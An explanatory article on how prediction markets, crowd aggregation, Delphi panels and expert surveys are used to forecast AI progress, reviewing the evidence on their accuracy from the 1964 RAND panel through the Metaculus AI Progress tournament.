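# Prediction markets and structured expert elicitation for forecasting AI progress

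## How prediction markets and structured elicitation produce a forecast

Prediction markets and structured expert elicitation turn many people's judgments into a numerical forecast. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. In structured elicitation, an organiser puts questions to experts under a fixed procedure and combines their numerical answers. Both methods predate modern AI by decades. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised the best-known elicitation procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. The University of Iowa ran a computerised market on the 1988 US presidential election.

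Forecasters use prediction markets and structured elicitation for AI progress because statistical models need a long run of comparable data. Records of the best score on a given benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) may go back only a year or two, and there is no past data on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Forecasts therefore have to rely on judgment, and the methods differ mainly in whose judgment they collect and how they combine it into one number.

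### Event contracts and their prices

An event contract is a tradable claim that usually pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract covers whether a company will release a certain AI model by 30 June. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so they would buy it at 60 cents. At 80 cents, they would instead buy a No contract, which pays $1 if the company does not release the model by then. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until the orders balance. If they balance at 70 cents, news sites report a 70% chance. When the date arrives, the exchange settles the contract by its resolution criteria, the written rules that define what counts as a release and which source decides.

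A contract on a real exchange seldom has a single price. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a contract on Kalshi, an exchange that US regulators licensed in 2020. On 7 May 2025, six days before the publication of April's consumer price index, a trader could buy Yes on monthly inflation above 0.3% for 32 cents, or No for 72 cents. Buying both cost $1.04 and was certain to pay $1. The extra four cents were the gap between what buyers had offered for Yes (28 cents) and what sellers wanted (32 cents). Kalshi displayed the price of the last trade, 28%. The gap hardly matters on a busy contract, but it can be wide when there is little trading.

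Whether such a price matches the average opinion of the traders depends on how they size their bets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out a convenient case. Their traders have logarithmic utility, which means that each extra dollar matters less the richer they are, and that they never stake everything on an uncertain event. A trader with wealth y and belief q who faces a price p then buys

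y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

contracts, and sells if the number is negative. Add up the orders, require purchases to equal sales, and the price comes out as the average belief, weighted by wealth. Three equally rich traders who believe 50%, 60% and 85% produce a price of 65 cents. If the most confident of them has twice the money of each of the others, the price is 70.

The economist Charles Manski had shown how much the interpretation of a price depends on the assumption about bet sizes. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) assumes that traders are indifferent to risk, and finds that the price fixes their average belief only to within an interval centred on that price. In the version that Bürgi and colleagues summarise, where traders stake all they have, the interval runs from p² to 2p − p², so at a price of 33 cents the average belief could be anywhere from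 11% to 55%. This is because a dollar buys about three Yes contracts at 33 cents but only one and a half No contracts at 67 cents, so the numbers of Yes and No contracts match only when twice as many dollars back No.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that Manski had chosen the extreme case. They calculated that when traders are ordinarily cautious about risk and their beliefs are spread over ten percentage points, the price usually falls within about one point of their average belief. The gap grows when opinions differ more widely and when the price is close to $0 or $1. Their reply is fair for prices in the middle of the range, but it doesn't show whether the traders' average belief is accurate, which can only be checked against outcomes.

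Prediction market prices are broadly accurate, but they persistently overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes. Bürgi and colleagues compared prices with results for 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and the errors shrank as the closing date approached. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and those on likely outcomes cost slightly too little. At low prices, a small error in probability can cause a large loss. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is only two percentage points too high, but its buyers lose 40% on average.

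On Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on a blockchain, the measured bias depends on how purchases are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used records of 588 million trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight and 19% when every dollar did, although the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. When they grouped related contracts by event and gave each event equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Events with many contracts accounted for the loss when contracts were weighted equally. A question about which of a dozen AI companies will lead a ranking is this kind of event, so its 3-cent and 5-cent prices may be too high. Direct evidence on such questions is scarce because technology contracts made up only 1% of the purchases.

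The accuracy of a market price also depends on how long the contract has left to run. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and estimated how far prices would have to move away from 50% to match what happened. Kalshi prices in the last hour before closing needed almost no correction. More than a month out, a price of 70 cents corresponded on average to a probability of about 75%. For political contracts between a week and a month before closing, Le estimated that 70 cents corresponded to roughly 82%. Distant prices probably need more correction partly because a trader's money stays locked up until the contract settles, which makes it unattractive to correct them. Le sorted the Kalshi contracts into six subjects, none of which was technology.

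### Crowd forecasts and how to combine them

A simpler approach is to ask people for probabilities, without any trading, and combine their answers into a crowd forecast. The forecast then depends on the formula chosen to combine them. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an event at 30%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 80%. The mean is 63%. The median, or middle answer, is 70%, and it would stay there even if the lowest forecaster went down to 1%. If the lowest forecaster has the best record of the five and is given double weight, the weighted mean is 57.5%.

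Many organisers then push the average towards 0 or 1, a step they call extremizing. The logic is that each person holds only part of the evidence. If five people have each found a different reason to say 70%, someone who knew all five reasons would probably go higher. (If all five read the same article, there is no case for going higher.) Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give the usual formula, in which p is the average and a sets the strength of the push:

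new p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1.5, the 63% above becomes 69%. Apart from a term for general bias towards Yes or No, this is the same correction that Le applied to market prices, so one method can adjust both averaged forecasts and market prices long before resolution when they are too close to 50%.

The settings for this remedy have to be derived from past forecasts on questions with known answers, which a new panel on a new subject does not have. Atanasov and colleagues derived theirs from several seasons of such questions. For ordinary forecasters, they used a = 1.5 and kept only the most recent fifth of the forecasts on each question, and they gave the most accurate person about sixteen times the weight of someone of middling accuracy.

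### The Delphi method, round by round

Experts in a meeting tend to defer to the senior person or to whoever talks most. The Delphi method, invented by Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey at RAND for a military problem, keeps its participants anonymous throughout, according to the OTexts online textbook chapter of the same name. Participants answer a question privately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. The average or median of the last round is the forecast.

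In a hypothetical panel, five experts estimate the best score any AI system will reach on a benchmark by the end of next year. The record today is 40%.

| Round | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 90 | 60 |
| 2 | 52 | 64 | 68 | 70 | 84 | 68 |
| 3 | 54 | 66 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 70 |

After the opening round, the facilitator sends everyone the median, the range of the middle estimates (55 to 65) and the experts' reasons, without names. Expert A has noticed that the last two models each added four points, and expects two more models to do the same. Expert E knows that scores on a similar test rose by thirty points once systems could write and run their own code, which nobody has yet tried on this test. Expert D has found errors in the answer key that make scores much above 90 impossible.

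In round 2, the experts in the middle of the panel raise their estimates because E's reason was new to them, and E's estimate drops a little because of D's reason. In round 3, hardly anyone changes their estimate, so the facilitator stops. The forecast is 70%. Expert A still disagrees, which the procedure allows. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, advise against using further rounds to force a consensus when panelists have solid grounds for differing.

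Much of the method's benefit comes from the exchange of reasons. If the panel had seen only the median of 60, E would have looked like an outlier and felt some pressure to move towards it. In an experiment that Rowe and Wright describe, accuracy improved most among panelists who received one another's reasons. They changed their forecasts less readily than panelists who saw only averages, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 experts of varied background, about three rounds and equal weights. In the classical version, the panelists begin with an open round in which they list the factors that matter, though most later studies omit it to save effort.

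Estimates that converge are not necessarily accurate. In the hypothetical panel, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates narrowed from 42 points to 26, and it would have narrowed just as much if E's account of the similar test had been wrong.

### Cooke's method and the IDEA protocol

Delphi gives every expert the same weight, while Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis, weights experts by their performance on test questions. These come from the same field as the real questions, and the organiser already knows the answers. For every quantity, the expert gives three estimates: a low one that the true value should fall below only 5% of the time, a middle one, and a high one that the true value should exceed only 5% of the time.

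With twenty test questions, about one true answer should fall below an expert's low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. The organiser runs a statistical test of how well the counts fit this pattern. A perfect fit scores 1. An expert whose ranges exclude the true answer eight times out of twenty, four times on each side, scores about 0.006. A separate score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can include the true answer by giving a range as wide as "between 0 and 100". The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the fit score is below a cutoff.

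Rowe and Wright point out that organisers who weight experts unequally rarely know who the best forecasters are, and that experts' ratings of their own confidence are a poor guide. Weighting experts by their answers to test questions addresses this, but the weights then depend entirely on those questions. For AI, an organiser might ask for the top score on a lesser-known benchmark eighteen months ago. An expert who follows the field may remember it, and remembering scores is a different skill from estimating the next jump.

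The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets the experts talk. Each expert looks into the question alone and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses them with a facilitator, who presses for evidence and clears up differences in how people have read the question. Afterwards each expert gives a final estimate in private, and the organiser averages these. In the invented panel, A could have asked E directly how similar the other test was.

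In "estimate-talk-estimate", a close relative of IDEA, the loudest person may sway the rest of the group, according to OTexts. Comparisons of its accuracy with Delphi's are inconclusive. Rowe and Wright list two studies that favored estimate-talk-estimate, three that found no notable difference and one that favored Delphi.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters average them over many questions.

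Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming 100% or hedging at 60% would worsen the expected score to 0.20.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% will happen. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. Suppose there are a hundred questions about whether particular AI systems will pass particular tests, and forty turn out Yes. One forecaster knows only that about 40% of such questions turn out Yes, and says 40% for every one. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which systems will pass. Another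 forecaster says 70% for fifty of the questions, of which 35 turn out Yes, and 10% for the other fifty, of which five do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has separated the likelier passes from the less likely ones. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.24 and the second's is 0.15. The whole difference comes from that separation, which statisticians call discrimination or resolution.

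A common benchmark for forecasters is 0.25, the Brier score earned by always saying 50%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) treats any higher score as worse than random. But a lower score may still show little skill. On questions where only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, and a low score may mean only that the questions were easy.

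### Evidence from outside AI

The best comparison of markets with crowd forecasts comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments during the tournament, and *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports the main test. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a market, where they traded with one another, or to a poll, where they stated probabilities alone or in teams and received Brier scores. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest in the early stages of long-running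 questions.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped lead the project, said in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that in theory markets should "always win". The design of the market may partly explain why polls could beat it. In the tournament's third season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned traders to that kind of market or to one where a computer program always offered to trade at a quoted price. Over 147 questions, the version with the program had a 14% lower Brier score, and its advantage was clearest soon after a question opened.

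For the final season, they compared this better market with team polls, and ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. The table gives the average Brier scores on 136 questions. These scores run from 0 to 2, so halving them gives a rough comparison with the numbers above.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
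| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using superforecasters instead of ordinary forecasters cut the error by about a fifth in both the market and the polls. The difference between market and poll was a third as large and could have been due to chance. The researchers measured the superforecasters' lead on new questions, so luck in the qualifying season cannot explain it. The comparison between the superforecasters' market and their polls is weaker evidence, because many superforecasters chose which to join or stayed with the method they knew. A plain average of about two dozen superforecasters beat a plain average of all 430 ordinary poll forecasters, so the number of people mattered little.

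Atanasov and colleagues split the scores into their parts and found that the superforecasters' polls were about as well calibrated as the ordinary polls. The superforecasters were better at discrimination, which means telling events that would happen from events that would not. Their market prices were also not extreme enough. Extremizing them with a = 1.32, a value that earlier data would have suggested, lowered the score from 0.173 to 0.161 and closed most of the gap with the polls. Market prices also don't capture everything traders know. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that prices combined with participants' own stated probabilities were more accurate than prices alone.

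The evidence for Delphi is older and thinner. In Rowe and Wright's count of studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Compared with the plain average of people who never interact, Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, again with two ties. These counts don't measure the size of the advantage. Only five of the twelve wins were significant improvements over the rounds, and two of those five may rest on the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better only under certain conditions, more often than not, or by a margin that could have been due to chance.

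Another weakness is that most studies tested simplified versions of the procedure on students, who often answered almanac questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. Rowe and Wright mention two findings in passing that seem more important for forecasting than the tally. In one study, Delphi did better than discussion groups on almanac questions but worse on actual forecasts. In another, it improved answers about when an event would occur but not about whether it would. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Overall, there is a reasonable case for using some structure, but only a weak one for choosing Delphi in particular.

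### What AI questions often lack

Half of the tournament's questions ran for 82 days or less. Forecasters updated as news came in and learned within months how well they had done. That feedback made it possible to choose the superforecasters, set the weights and decide how strongly to extremize. The market studies cover similar spans. Bürgi and colleagues looked at prices up to ten days before closing, and Le's longest category begins at one month. Many of the AI questions that people care about most run for five, ten or thirty years. Using superforecasters for them means assuming that skill at forecasting next quarter's elections carries over to forecasting technology in 2040, which the tournament results cannot test.

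The tournament also settled between 85 and 147 questions each season, so luck largely averaged out. AGI will arrive only once, if at all. If a forecaster gives it a 10% chance by some date and it arrives by then, the forecaster scores 0.81, but nobody can tell from that one result whether 10% was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

Resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event happened, are harder to write for AI progress than for an election, which has an official winner. Suppose a question asks whether any AI system will score 85% on a certain benchmark this year. A company reports 91% with special software wrapped around its model, and an outside tester gets 78% without that software. The answer depends on the wording of criteria written months earlier, perhaps by someone who didn't think of this case, so forecasters have to predict how the criteria will be applied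 as well as what AI can do. If the question uses a term like AGI, two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether the event has happened.

Some AI questions avoid most of these problems. A question about the top score on a named public leaderboard in three months has about as short a horizon, and is about as easy to check, as any in the tournament. The earlier evidence should apply reasonably well to such questions, provided the panel has forecast enough of them to show who is good at it.

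## Delphi studies and expert surveys about AI

### The RAND automation panel of 1964

More than sixty years ago, experts first used the Delphi method to predict when machine intelligence would arrive, so most of their predicted dates have now passed. Gordon and Helmer (1964) ran six panels at RAND for *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, covering scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and typically returned 14 or 15 replies to each.

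The experts first suggested possible developments, then divided their probability for each one among a series of periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to calculate the year by which each expert gave the event an even chance. They reported the median of those years as the group's forecast, along with the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. On several panels, including automation, they also asked for the year by which the experts were 90% confident the event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year. For an event with an even chance by 1979, fifteen years away, the 90% year would typically be about 1991.

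The automation items are listed in order of median date. A system to track all air traffic came second, at 1974, and widespread automatic decision-making by management came twelfth, at 1979, so the items between them had medians from 1974 to 1979. The same reasoning gives rough dates for some later items.

| Development | Panel's median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search of legal information | 1974–1979 | Lexis, a commercial search service, opened in 1973 |
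| Machine translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Fluent general translation came with neural networks, from about 2016 |
| Automation of office work and services that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Did not happen |
| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | Not before the 2020s |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis run in some cities, but people still do most driving |
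| Direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | Implants let some paralysed people control a computer, but do not make them more intelligent |
| Centralised wiretapping | 2024 or later | Leaked documents revealed bulk interception in 2013 |

About half of events should arrive after their even-chance dates, so missing one is not in itself a mistake. But translation came roughly 25 years after the date by which the panelists were typically 90% sure it would arrive. The panel did better on legal search, which mostly needed storage and word matching. It was badly wrong about tasks that required a machine to handle language or reason about unfamiliar questions. The panel was not always too optimistic, as the wiretapping item shows.

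The science panel also considered automatic translation, and its median fell between 1971 and 1975, so two panels agreed closely on a date about forty years too early. The panels were hardly independent, since Gordon and Helmer sent every participant the questionnaires for all six panels, and some people answered for panels other than their own. Even without this overlap, experts in 1964 would have shared much of the same knowledge about computers and the same gaps in it.

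Almost all of the automation panel thought that unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The majority thought that countermeasures would prevent the worst of it. They rated retraining and creating new kinds of jobs among the most promising. Gordon and Helmer themselves suggested that paid work might become a privilege, because only the most able people would be needed to run the economy.

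### A narrower range around the wrong date

The item on machine intelligence is the most instructive because Gordon and Helmer changed the question between rounds. They first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the replies were "never". They then asked when there would be a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round, they added a note that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

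The first change replaced the event with an easier one, so the fall in the number of people who said "never" tells us little about persuasion. The second change cleared up what the question meant, which is a real benefit of having several rounds. It also left the panel more confident in a wrong answer. Machines that could take a general written test arrived with the large language models of the 2020s, inside the earlier range and well outside the final one. (An exact date is hard to give, because it depends on the test and on whether the model had seen its questions in training.)

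The final range of 16 years was narrow even by the study's own standards. Across all the panels, the range was on average about as long as the time until the event, which in this case was 26 years.

Answers narrowed on most of the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated. The typical final range was five-eighths as wide as the initial one. The automation panel's answers narrowed least, to about three-quarters of their initial range. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the forecasts were reliable, and their list of the study's faults is still a good one. Panel membership changed during the study, many questions were ambiguous, and some asked for a single date for something that would happen gradually. They also partly accepted the objection that medians work against a lone dissenter who may be right, and regretted not pressing minorities harder for their reasons.

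### A Delphi about how to forecast AI

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the Delphi method in *Forecasting AI Progress* to decide what researchers in AI forecasting should work on, whereas the RAND study had used it to produce dates. They invited 32 experts, mainly with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, the experts answered four open questions, including which problems researchers should prioritise and which methods they should use. The organisers merged the answers into lists and sent them back for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated the entries from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

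The exercise stopped there, without the usual Delphi step in which experts see the group's ratings and revise their own.

The research question rated most important was how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, with an average importance of 4.62. The second was how to use forecasts to inform decision-makers, at 4.54. The table shows some of the ratings for methods.

| Method | Importance | Feasibility | People who rated importance |
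|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of statistics and judgment | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Identifying clear forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 | 7 |
| Extrapolation of trends | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |
| Calibration training | 2.79 | 3.98 | 7 |
| Average of all methods | 3.64 | 3.88 | |

Raters scored Delphi close to average and prediction markets half a point lower. With seven or eight raters, that gap could easily be due to chance, particularly since opinions varied more about markets than about almost any other method. People who agree to join a Delphi may also think better of the method than people who decline.

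The low score for tournaments is harder to explain, because the experts' top question was how to validate forecasts, and tournaments do this by scoring people on questions that resolve. Perhaps the raters doubted that the results of geopolitical tournaments would carry over to AI.

Surveys made up much of the work on AI timelines when Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote their research agenda. They counted twelve major ones since 2006. They proposed more use of both Delphi panels and prediction market records, mostly to find better questions. For instance, a panel could write AI questions that would resolve soon, and researchers could compare these with the questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Researchers could also examine technology questions from past prediction markets to see which had been well specified. The agenda includes ratings of what a dozen people thought worth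 studying in 2020, but no probabilities that could be scored.

### What later Delphi studies asked for

Researchers have since run many Delphi studies about AI, mostly about its use in one sector, such as health care, education or manufacturing. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) argues that very few dealt with how to govern AI, citing a review, *The future of artificial intelligence* (Alon, Haidar and colleagues, 2025). These studies are therefore a poor source of forecasts of general capability, and the form of their answers is often a problem too.

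Delphi studies usually aim for agreement among experts. *The future of artificial intelligence in emergency medical services* describes three rounds with 27 experts, who agreed on 81 statements and did not agree on seven. An ambulance service can use the agreed statements to learn what specialists expect, but those statements can't be compared with outcomes in the way that "a 50% chance by 1990" can unless each has a date and a probability.

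Ojanen and colleagues attached dates to several statements in their study of European AI policy, which had 29 participants over two rounds in 2024. One statement was that strong instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade. Participants rated its likelihood on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the average was 2.91, slightly below neutral. Its desirability averaged 4.38. In 2030, people should be able to judge whether the statement came true, if they can agree on what counts as a strong instrument. They still won't be able to compute a Brier score, because nobody specified what probability "likely" stood for.

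The design was sound because the study was a policy Delphi, a variant meant to bring out disagreement and map the options. The second round had new questions and new participants, and only 12 of its 19 respondents had answered the first. The study's main result, that experts doubted they would get the policies they most wanted, doesn't depend on precise probabilities, but it is much less useful to a forecaster.

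SBS's *2023/2024 Study on Future Societal Scenario for 2025–2040* (2025) combined a Delphi survey with a probability model and reported a "high probability" that AI-induced unemployment would reach 40–50%. Checking this forecast would require deciding how to separate unemployment caused by AI from other unemployment, and by what year within the scenario the figure should be reached. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer's panel made a more precise forecast of a similar event, giving a share of the workforce and a year by which it had an even chance of happening, so that forecast could be checked and was wrong.

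### Expert ratings of what AI can do now

Experts also disagree about what current AI can do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has asked panels of computer scientists whether current AI could answer questions from its test of adult skills. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) reports that the 2021 panel thought AI could answer about 80% of the reading questions, compared with about 55% in the 2016 panel's estimate. The 2021 panel split on mathematics, partly because some members imagined a system built for a particular kind of question and others imagined one system that could handle them all.

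The OECD later widened the exercise into its AI Capability Indicators (2025), which rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving and manipulation of objects. Each scale has five levels, and the top one corresponds to full human ability. These ratings describe current AI, so anyone with access to a system can check them, which is an advantage over most forecasts. They can also help explain why forecasts differ, since two people who predict different dates for human-level mathematics may disagree about how good AI is at mathematics today.

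### Surveys of thousands of AI researchers

The best-known expert forecasts of AI come from surveys in which each person answers once, without seeing anyone else's answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported the largest of these in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered it. In both this survey and a smaller one in 2022, the team asked when each of two events would have an even chance of having happened.

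Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by researchers, describes how the answers changed.

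| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |
| Gap between the two | 104 years | 69 years | |

The obvious explanation for the shift is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys. The surveys can't confirm this because they didn't follow a fixed group of people, so some of the change may come from differences in who replied. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a later project, surveys the same experts repeatedly for this reason. A 13-year shift in a single year is also a reason not to treat the figures as precise, and the 2047 estimate reflects opinion in 2023, not now.

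The respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. This gap between the two rows is stranger than the movement within them. Every occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Full automation of labour should therefore come at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or before it.

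Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. This could explain a long delay, since firms and regulators take time to adopt new technology. But it doesn't fit the questionnaire, in which Grace and colleagues asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway. If so, they answered a different question, and the date of 2116 partly reflects how respondents interpreted the word "automation".

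The order of the questions may matter too. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent only one of the two versions. Before answering the main question, those given the labour version estimated dates for particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Because no one answered both versions, hardly anyone had reason to notice that the two similar groups gave contradictory answers, and each respondent's own views may have been consistent.

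Answers also depend on how the question asks for a probability. Some respondents gave the year by which the probability would reach a fixed level, such as 50%, while others gave the probability by a fixed year. The second form tends to produce later dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, these framing effects can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the shift between 2022 and 2023 for high-level machine intelligence. The shift can still be real, since both surveys mixed the same question forms, but it would be a mistake to treat 2047 as accurate to within a few years.

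Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought in 2020 that surveys were probably more useful for short- and medium-term questions than for dating events as abstract as high-level machine intelligence. The 69-year gap supports their view. A planner who wants to know when AI could do most jobs could reach opposite conclusions about whether today's children will need a career, depending on which of the two dates they take from the same survey.

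### Whether feedback would close the gap

A Delphi study could probably remove much of this inconsistency. An organiser would ask every panelist for both dates, show them the group's answers, and share the argument that a machine able to do every task could do every job. Panelists who had taken the question to be about adoption could correct their reading. Those who believed some jobs involve more than tasks, such as bearing responsibility for a decision, could say so, and the organiser could reword the question to include or exclude that part of the job. Asking each panelist for both a year and a probability, and having them reconcile the two, would also remove some of the framing effect.

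None of this determines which date should move. Panelists could bring the labour date forward to 2047, push the machine intelligence date back to 2116, or settle near 2080 because it lies between the two. All three results would be consistent, but the last would suggest that panelists had compromised without learning anything. Panelists can also converge on the wrong date, as the 1964 panel did when asked about IQ tests.

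The feedback would need to include reasons for the forecasts, since Rowe and Wright's evidence suggests that this works better than giving averages alone. Gordon and Helmer had already noted that anonymous feedback still exerts a mild social pressure, and they asked for research that would separate the effects of pressure and persuasion. For AI, that research would need questions with known answers, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

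A large survey is also hard to run as a Delphi, because a facilitator can read and fairly summarise the reasons of 15 people but not easily those of 2,778. One compromise would be to keep the large survey and run a Delphi with a random sample of its respondents. If the sample's two dates moved closer together after respondents exchanged reasons, the original gap probably came from the wording of the questions. To learn whether the new dates were more accurate, the organiser would have to include questions that resolve within months, and give half the panel the reasons and the other half only the median.

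## Crowd forecasts of AI benchmarks and milestones, 2019 to 2026

Crowd forecasting projects have produced many more scorable forecasts of AI progress than expert surveys and Delphi panels, which have produced few. This is because the projects' organisers usually ask for a number on a specific date, such as the best score on a benchmark next June. Three of these projects have run long enough for people to compare the forecasts with what happened. In the first two, forecasters tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In the third, which covered 2025, they were close on most benchmarks but predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies reached.

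### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting website Metaculus, with cash prizes for accuracy. The questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts on those 69 as they stood when each question closed. All 69 were about quantities, so forecasters spread their probability over a range of values.

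To look for bias, Prieto checked where each outcome fell within the forecast. If the crowd gave a score a 90% chance of being below 60 and it turned out to be 60, the outcome fell at the 90th percentile. With an unbiased crowd, outcomes should fall evenly across the percentiles. They did over all 69 questions, but opposite errors had cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in research papers and computing power. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology share prices, though chance could explain that.

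| Category | Resolved questions | Outcomes that showed more progress than the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 20 |
| Numbers of research papers | 17 | 2 |
| Computing power | 10 | 2 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 |

Whether this crowd appears to overestimate or underestimate AI progress therefore depends on the mix of questions. If there had been twice as many questions about research papers, the same people would have appeared to overestimate it.

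Most of the errors on benchmarks were small. In February 2021, forecasters expected the record on COCO, a test of locating objects in photographs, to barely change by June. They put half of their probability between 57.3 and 57.6 points. A new paper beat the record about a month later, and by June the record was 58.7. The forecast was wrong by little more than a point, but it was so narrow that the outcome fell at its 97th percentile. On some other image benchmarks, the crowd's estimate also settled around the existing record as weeks passed without a new one. Researchers tend to publish around conferences, so a few months without a new record are weak evidence about the trend.

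Some of the overestimates were much larger. Forecasters expected the best graphics processor to deliver about 69 points of performance per dollar in January 2022, but the actual figure was 23. Supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners had probably pushed up prices. Technology shares had slumped by February 2023, and the forecasters' estimate of Alphabet's market value for that month was 75% too high. They also expected about 9,600 papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, but researchers posted about 8,100.

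The results are consistent with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lagged behind, but Prieto doubted this interpretation. Many of the supercomputers in the computing questions mostly run numerical simulations and do little AI work. Counts of papers over a few months depend on conference dates, and the price of graphics processors during a shortage is a poor guide to AI research. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after.

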